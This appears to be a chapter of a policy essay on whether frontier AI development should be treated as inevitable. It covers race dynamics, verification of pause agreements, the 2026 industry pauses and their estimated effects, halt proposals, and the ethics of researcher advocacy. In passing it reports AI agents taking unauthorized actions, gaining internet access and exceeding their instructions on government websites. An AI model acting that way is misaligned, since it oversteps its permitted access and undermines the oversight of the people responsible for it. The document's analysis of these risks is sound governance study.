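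## Whether continued development should be taken as given

An if-then rule that would halt training is worth drafting only if a government might one day use it. Many advisers doubt that any government will, so they concentrate on making continued development safer. They call this realism, a word that people use for at least three claims:

- Frontier development will continue, which is a forecast.
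- Advice should assume that it will, which is a rule for advisers.
- It ought to continue, which is a value judgement.

An adviser can accept the forecast that AI development will continue without treating it as given. A doctor may expect a patient to keep smoking and still recommend stopping, because the patient makes the decision and the advice might work. Similarly, a minister with the power to restrict training can affect whether it continues, so a forecast about training is partly a forecast of what that minister will do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it to 2040. The group therefore expects development to continue in the long run, but it still advises governments to slow it.

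An adviser can also follow the rule without making the value judgement, just as hospital planners assume there will be some drunk driving without approving of it.

Someone can believe that development should continue without assuming that it will. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and opposes a pause because it might succeed in slowing development. wolajacy warns that a pause would probably scare off investors and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

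In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei combined two of these claims, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause, but only the rivalry with authoritarian states also bears on whether a pause is possible. An official who reads the essay therefore needs separate evidence on feasibility.

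### The race argument

The usual case for taking development as given has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Several rivals are competing to build frontier AI.
2. If one of them stops, the others overtake it.
3. Rivals can't verify an agreement to stop together.
4. Governments will not make them stop.
5. Development will therefore continue.
6. Useful research therefore takes continued development as given.

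The last step also assumes that research is useful only if it fits the most likely future.

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help start one. China also has less computing power than the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

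Comparing two sites doesn't show how two countries compare, and Chinese companies can partly make up for scarce chips by training on the outputs of American models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The closest race is therefore among American companies, and one government has authority over all of them.

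A company that stopped for good would surely fall behind. But Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that racing to build AI can be a bad choice even for a selfish competitor if the AI might kill the winner.

Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a rival's win at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If it stops, the rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance, so stopping is worth 54. If it races and there is no catastrophe, it has an even chance of winning. Racing is worth 64 if it raises the chance of catastrophe to 20%, but only 48 if it raises it to 40%. Now suppose the developer values a rival's win at only 20. Even with a 40% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 36 and stopping 18. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how bad it would be for a rival to win, which no capability test can measure.

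The size of the US lead over China also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. It might last longer than it appears to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This effect would weaken as Chinese companies caught up and had less to copy.

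In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND examined how rival countries could verify an agreement on AI by checking one another's large-scale AI work without exposing secrets. They found six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies involved still had to be built or thoroughly tested.

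Inspectors only need to catch a violation before the cheater gains much from it. If they have a 20% chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have a 93% chance of noticing it within a year, which is good enough if the cheater needs a year to gain a decisive advantage. If the cheater needs only two months, the chance of noticing in time falls to 36%. Faster AI progress therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce, even if the inspectors are just as good.

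The rule also has to be hard to evade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover call this good but weaker than other proposals, because developers could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem less advanced than it was.

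Verification is easier inside one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators. Amodei accepts that checking compliance in authoritarian countries would be much harder.

Amodei himself gave a reason in June to doubt that governments will act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The White House accord in September is another reason for doubt, because it left companies to police themselves.

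But the US government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Grace lists other technologies that societies have held back despite their value, including human cloning and geoengineering, often without a world government or even a treaty. The realist can reply that blocking one company's models for 18 days is much easier than limiting a whole industry for years. And few of Grace's examples would have given a country that went ahead anyway a large military advantage within months.

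In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks developers could agree to a pause without any government involvement, or California could order one. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach. These routes weaken the fourth premise, but they may all fail.

Together, the premises give good reasons to expect development to continue for now, but weaker reasons to ignore the possibility that it will not. An adviser who prepares for an unlikely future can still be useful if the stakes in that future are high and few others are preparing for it.

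### Restraint in practice

Researchers have stopped valuable work before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

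Parson credits the small community and public funding, but the moratorium also had a narrow scope and a clear purpose. Biologists could do other research during the seven months, and they knew they needed to work out how to handle the organisms safely. Also, no companies were preparing to sell shares based on the postponed experiments.

The AI pauses of 2026 took place under much stronger commercial pressure. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Kahn (2026) gives the pause's length as two weeks. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

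Anthropic then disclosed on 1 September that it had slowed some of its own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI's pause was therefore less isolated than it had looked in August.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so because a research model had gained limited internet access. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead linked the decision to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The magazine also reported that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident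 in its additional safeguards, and that the company expected to need more pauses.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

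Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on news of the pause. One day's trading can't show what a longer pause would cost, and investors may have bought because they expected this one to cost very little.

### How much time the 2026 measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the estimate assumes Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the postponed run should start from a better design. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect on dangerous capabilities.

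Both descriptions could be right. Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead, even if it hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. The delay could also be worthwhile without postponing those systems at all, if Anthropic uses it to protect the weights from theft.

Amodei announced another measure on the same day. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a law that would set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first. Forecasters have estimated the effect of each:

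| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
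| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result rests on the same untested assumptions and is not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

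A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock still estimate a total delay of 126 days, because the wait recurs with each new model. That is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Even if Anthropic waited the full 14 days each time, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

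These pauses show that leading companies can stop some training, move staff to safety work and start again, but not that rivals would honour a long agreement, since no company had to trust another's promise for years. They also can't show that a coordinated pause would gain only days. Anthropic's delay has little effect in the model because other research continues, so a common limit on the computing power companies use for AI research, which Lifland prefers, could have a much larger effect. But companies would have more reason to cheat during a long pause, and if chip factories kept running, developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended and recover some of the lost time.

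Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's changes of pace a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies must use the extra time to install serious preventive controls.

### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Amodei's word "infeasible" could mean that a pause is impossible or that it is unlikely to succeed. The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith separated these meanings in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic pressure, weak institutions and hostile public opinion, only make it less likely. The more feasible of two possible outcomes is the one people would be more likely to achieve if they tried.

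A pause in AI development is physically possible, so the obstacles to it depend on human decisions. The chance that governments attempt a pause is also separate from the chance that they succeed if they do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States and China seriously attempt a joint slowdown, and a 40% chance that they succeed if they attempt it. A forecaster would then put the chance of a successful slowdown at 4%. An adviser who reported this figure as the slowdown's feasibility would mislead the two governments, because it already counts their own reluctance as an obstacle. To decide whether to make the attempt, they need to know that it would have a 40% chance of success.

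People can weaken soft constraints over time. For example, engineers can build and test monitoring devices, and governments can get used to sharing sensitive information. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. If this work raised a slowdown's chance of success from 40% to 60%, a slowdown would become more feasible even if neither government had yet decided to try.

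That doesn't make every unlikely goal worth pursuing. Pursuing one takes money and political goodwill, and a failed negotiation could leave governments more suspicious than before. A pause could also be feasible but a bad idea, so Amodei's argument about whether it is desirable would need a separate answer.

### Forecasts that help bring themselves about

Forecasting a race between AI developers can change how likely the race is. Suppose each of five developers would pause if it expected at least three of the other four to pause, and would otherwise continue. A forecast of either a race or a pause would then come true if all five believed it, even though the developers want the same things in both cases. So a race that follows a forecast of one doesn't prove that a pause was impossible.

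A public promise or reliable inspections could move the developers from racing to pausing, but only if enough of them would prefer to pause. If one of the five developers will race whatever happens, the other four can still hold to a pause. If two will, each of the remaining three can count on only two others, which is too few, and the pause collapses. A realist who knows that two developers are determined to race is therefore right to take continued development as given.

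Officials mostly adopt measures that someone has already prepared. If advisers never design a slowdown because they think governments won't want one, a government that changes its mind will have no good plan to adopt. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". Yet he also described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable". That belief can also help bring about what it predicts, especially when the head of a leading developer expresses it.

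Forecasts can also have the opposite effect. A warning that AI will soon automate its own research might persuade governments to slow AI development, which would make the warning look wrong. Advisers can reduce both problems by stating what they have assumed about their readers' decisions.

### One memo for more than one future

An adviser who isn't sure whether development will continue can write conditional advice, which gives a plan for each possibility. Here is an invented memo to a minister whose government has its own AI testing centre:

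- If development continues: Expect more capable models every few months. Ask developers to let our testers and the security teams of hospitals and utilities use each new model before the public does, and fund the repairs now so that these teams can use the time.
- If governments can slow it: Propose a common limit on the computing power that developers use for AI research, with inspectors in large data centres. Agree in advance which safety results would lift the limit and what we will do if a major country refuses to join.
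- In both cases: Require developers to report incidents, protect their weights and admit outside evaluators. Record where large numbers of AI chips are, and measure how much AI research AI already does.
- When to change plans: Move to the slowdown plan if Washington and Beijing open talks on limits, or if the leading developers accept common inspections. Review the decision by 1 March 2027 even if neither happens.

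The memo lets the minister prepare for a slowdown without assuming one will happen. This can be worthwhile even if, as a realist may object, staff are scarce and the government will probably never use the plan. A plan with a 5% chance of use is worth writing if its benefits when used would be more than 20 times its cost. Drafting a few pages and testing some monitoring equipment could easily meet that standard, while building a full inspection agency might not.

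Some of the shared measures help one plan more than the other, so they need checking. A record of AI chips makes a limit easier to enforce, so developers may oppose the record as a first step towards a limit. Better protection for model weights helps both plans. It keeps models from criminals, and it makes a pause less risky by stopping rivals from stealing what a paused company has built.

Supporters of a pause could object that officials will read the plan for continued development and never reach the harder one, though the fixed review date makes that less likely. A more serious problem is that Jurkovic thinks a pause or drastic slowdown may be needed within 6 to 12 months in futures where AI rapidly improves itself before the leading company has learned to align it. If he is right about those futures, repairing hospital software won't prevent the catastrophe, and the minister should put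 most effort into slowing development now.

Lifland and Amodei both give conditional advice. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei would continue more slowly, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The minister could ask Lifland what China would have to do to show that it was determined to race, and ask Amodei which test result would persuade Anthropic to stop.

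## When researchers argue for restraint

Lifland and Amodei each say when they would stop or resume. Other researchers and campaigners call outright for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Their proposals cover different systems and end under different conditions, so an official told only that "experts want a pause" doesn't know what those experts are asking for.

### Four proposals for a halt

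The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about misaligned AI since the 2000s, drafted an international agreement in November 2025. A year later, four non-profits asked a California court to intervene.

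| Proposal | What it would halt | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | At least six months | None stated, though developers were to adopt shared safety rules in the meantime |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
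| MIRI agreement, November 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations anywhere, and research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspection | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Open to negotiation; suggestions include years of success in alignment research |
| Lawsuit, 12 November 2026 | Five developers' work on systems more capable than their best on that date, and AI-run research towards such systems | No end date reported | None reported |

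Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause, with a government moratorium if developers didn't act quickly. It did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training computation, and accepted that the new regulators and audits the letter asked for would take longer than six months. The letter also asked for rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A developer that treated this as a condition for resuming might still be paused, since METR could not confirm in 2026 that Anthropic's models were well aligned.

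The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has conditions, but nobody has said who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has "most" tasks, which developers would reach sooner. Signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed it described it in Asia Times as a global ban.

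MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is much more precise. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The upper limit is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold and about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

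A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They would have inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and they think this is practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

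Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the US lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such estimates are guesses will find the drawbacks much too great. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments are not yet willing to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

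The lawsuit can proceed without a government that is willing to act. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of breaking a California law on unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they consider five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their objection that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

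EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the order the plaintiffs want. A judge who granted it would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at something else counts as "more capable". The order has no end date, but this matters less than it would in a statute because California courts can change or lift an injunction when the facts change. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial, but thinks it will be much harder to show that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. No court had ruled by mid-November.

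Developers also face the opposite accusation. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies that want to pause together may therefore need a government's permission.

### What could pass and what is needed

People who want restraint disagree about what to tell officials. Some recommend only measures that could pass, such as incident reporting or audits. A minister has limited time, and an adviser who asks for a worldwide halt may not get a second meeting. In California, the lighter SB 53 passed after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Partial measures can also do some good immediately.

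Others think advisers should say what they believe is necessary, because officials can't weigh an option that nobody states. Suppose ten researchers privately favour a halt, but each recommends audits because audits could pass. The minister hears ten experts ask for audits and reasonably concludes that none of them thinks a halt is needed.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, set out to discuss the risks clearly, honestly and directly with UK lawmakers. Its policy adviser García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The number of meetings had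 doubled by the time of a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 110 UK lawmakers who have recognised superintelligence as a national security threat, and two debates in the Lords.

This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't automatically make lawmakers refuse to engage. It is weaker evidence that candour works better than caution, because nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers more cautiously. The figures are ControlAI's own, the lawmakers who agreed to meet may have been unusually sympathetic, and 110 is only about 6% of the members of the UK's legislatures. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a ban.

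The most concrete result of ControlAI's outreach so far is an amendment sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties in March 2026. It would let a minister order data centres or AI models to shut down in a catastrophic emergency. According to *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, this was the first time Parliament had considered binding powers of this kind, though the Commons had not yet debated the amendment. The amendment falls far short of ControlAI's goal of preventing superintelligence, but the group's candour about that goal did not stop lawmakers from proposing a smaller measure.

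An ambitious demand might make a smaller one look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a version of this idea in 2022, using descriptions of animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical goals did not have this effect. The result gives little support to the idea that asking for a halt will by itself help audit requirements pass.

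Advisers who judge what could pass are making a political forecast, and politicians may be better placed to make it. In autumn 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The bill may well fail, but an adviser who had left a halt off the list of options because they expected no senator to propose one would have forecast wrongly.

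Advisers can avoid much of this conflict by stating separately what they think should be done and what they think can pass. A researcher could tell the minister, "I would stop training larger models. I doubt you can pass that this year. The audit bill is worth passing, but it would not prevent the danger I am most worried about." The minister then learns what the researcher believes and still has something to do. The minister might end the meeting after the first sentence, but ControlAI's experience suggests that this happens less often than cautious advisers fear.

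### Research against advocacy

Candid advice helps only if someone is there to give it to policymakers. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in a 2025 series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that the field employs about three researchers for every advocate and should reverse the ratio. He wrote that good ideas don't become policy on their own, and that most governance research is too abstract to help in a political fight. The first post was partly an appeal for money for his organisation, as he openly said, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

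Critics replied that a field needs many more ideas than it turns into bills. Green-Lowe agreed, but objected to spending five to ten times as much time proposing ideas as drafting bills, because drafting is harder. In a reply to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he listed court cases, boycotts, corporate charters and voluntary standards when asked what advocates could achieve besides regulation. Other readers pointed out that failed advocacy can make an issue partisan or entrench a bad law, while failed research usually wastes only effort.

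A funder can't decide between research and advocacy from the three-to-one ratio alone, because the decision depends on what one more researcher or one more advocate would add. That changes with the evidence available. Representative Ted Lieu called for regulation of frontier models in 2023, but in 2024 he told POLITICO that fear was not enough and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm", according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. An advocate without research could not have answered him. By late 2026 the breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare had provided much better evidence, and the more plausible shortage was of people who could turn it into workable bills.

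### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Researchers often avoid advocacy because they expect it to damage their credibility. The communication researcher John Kotcher and four colleagues tested that expectation in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to read one of six social-media posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high for five of the posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

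About 206 people read each post. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). The experiment could therefore have missed smaller losses of trust, which might add up for a scientist who campaigns for years.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), by the economist Floyd Zhang, found much greater harm. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and the others about the journal's visual design. Among Trump supporters, learning of the endorsement sharply reduced trust in *Nature*, cut requests for its articles on vaccines by more than a third, and lowered trust in scientists generally.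 It barely changed Biden supporters' trust, and there was little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The two results are compatible, because supporting a policy is different from supporting a candidate. They suggest that AI researchers lose little by giving a general warning but may lose more by making a specific, contested demand. A halt to development is such a demand, like the nuclear plants. It is not yet tied to one party. The superintelligence statement's signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. But that could change. Swenson reports that Democrats who won back Congress in November want regulation, while Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. If a halt becomes a Democratic cause, Zhang's experiment will be a better guide than Kotcher's to the effects of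 supporting it.

Neither study shows how officials would react. The participants were members of the public who read one short message, whereas a minister may meet the same adviser many times and can ask questions. The studies also measured trust but not whether it was justified, and a reader who learns that a scientist leaves out inconvenient findings should trust that scientist less.

### The same tests for those who want to go faster

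Researchers and companies that argue for faster development or lighter rules are advocates too. Officials can ask them what they would permit, for how long, and which finding would make them reconsider. The White House accord does as badly on this test as the pause letter, because it specifies no finding that would delay a release.

Lobbyists for lighter rules have had a good deal of access. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, said in the same POLITICO report that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. IBM may have been right, but it sells AI, and a member of Congress would need to know what evidence IBM had presented and what it had left out.

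Under US law, investors get more of this information than officials do. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a share sale worth up to $64 billion, and its filing warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, according to the non-profits' complaint. Lobbying law requires companies to report whom they lobby for and how much they spend, but not to tell a senator about evidence against their position.

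Campaigners for restraint have interests too. They depend on donors who share their fears, and they can overstate their case. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, which is a different question. The poll result closest to the statement was that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

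Both sides can also say how events have changed their minds. Developers have trained far more powerful systems than GPT-4 since 2023 without the kind of catastrophe that the pause letter's signatories feared. Three years is weak evidence about a rare disaster, but signatories who expected one by now should say so. Those who dismissed loss of control as speculation owe a similar account of the Hugging Face breach. Two invented statements show what a useful disclosure might contain:

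- From a campaigner for a halt: My salary comes from donors who want development to stop. I would accept a shorter halt if outside teams could reliably find the hidden goals that other researchers had deliberately trained into test models.
- From a developer's head of policy: I own shares that would lose value if this bill passed. I would support the bill if our agents broke into another outside system after we had fixed the flaws we know about.

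### Three ways to organise research and advocacy

The first option is to keep research and advocacy in separate organisations. METR, for instance, reviews developers' claims about risk, while ControlAI campaigns. The best argument for this is that opponents of a halt can accept METR's findings without helping a campaign they dislike. Developers are also more likely to give unreleased models to an evaluator that isn't suing them or asking Parliament to stop them. But researchers who never draft a bill may not learn what legislators need, as Green-Lowe complained. The separation may also be superficial if the same donors pay for both organisations.

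Alternatively, one organisation can do both research and advocacy and label each publication as one or the other. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and also argues for slowing development. Its forecasters can notice when a proposal depends on a shaky assumption, and its readers can follow the reasoning from prediction to recommendation in one place. But labels may not protect trust in the research. *Nature* published its endorsement as an editorial, separate from its scientific papers, and Trump supporters still asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines.

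Researchers can also advocate openly alongside their evidence, as Scher and colleagues do when they call preventing superintelligence the "only acceptable solution". Readers then know which way the researchers lean and can look for evidence the researchers have neglected. Open advocacy also brings the people who understand a danger best into a debate that would otherwise be left to paid lobbyists and less informed campaigners. Kotcher's experiment suggests that individual scientists can often advocate without losing much credibility, at least when their demands are not too contentious.

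How much readers have to take on trust is a good guide to whether researchers should combine their work with campaigning. Anyone can check Scher and colleagues' reasoning about computing thresholds, so it remains useful despite their support for a halt. METR sometimes relies on evidence that readers can't see, so they can judge its findings only by its reputation. An evaluator in that position has the most to lose from campaigning, whether for a halt or for faster development.
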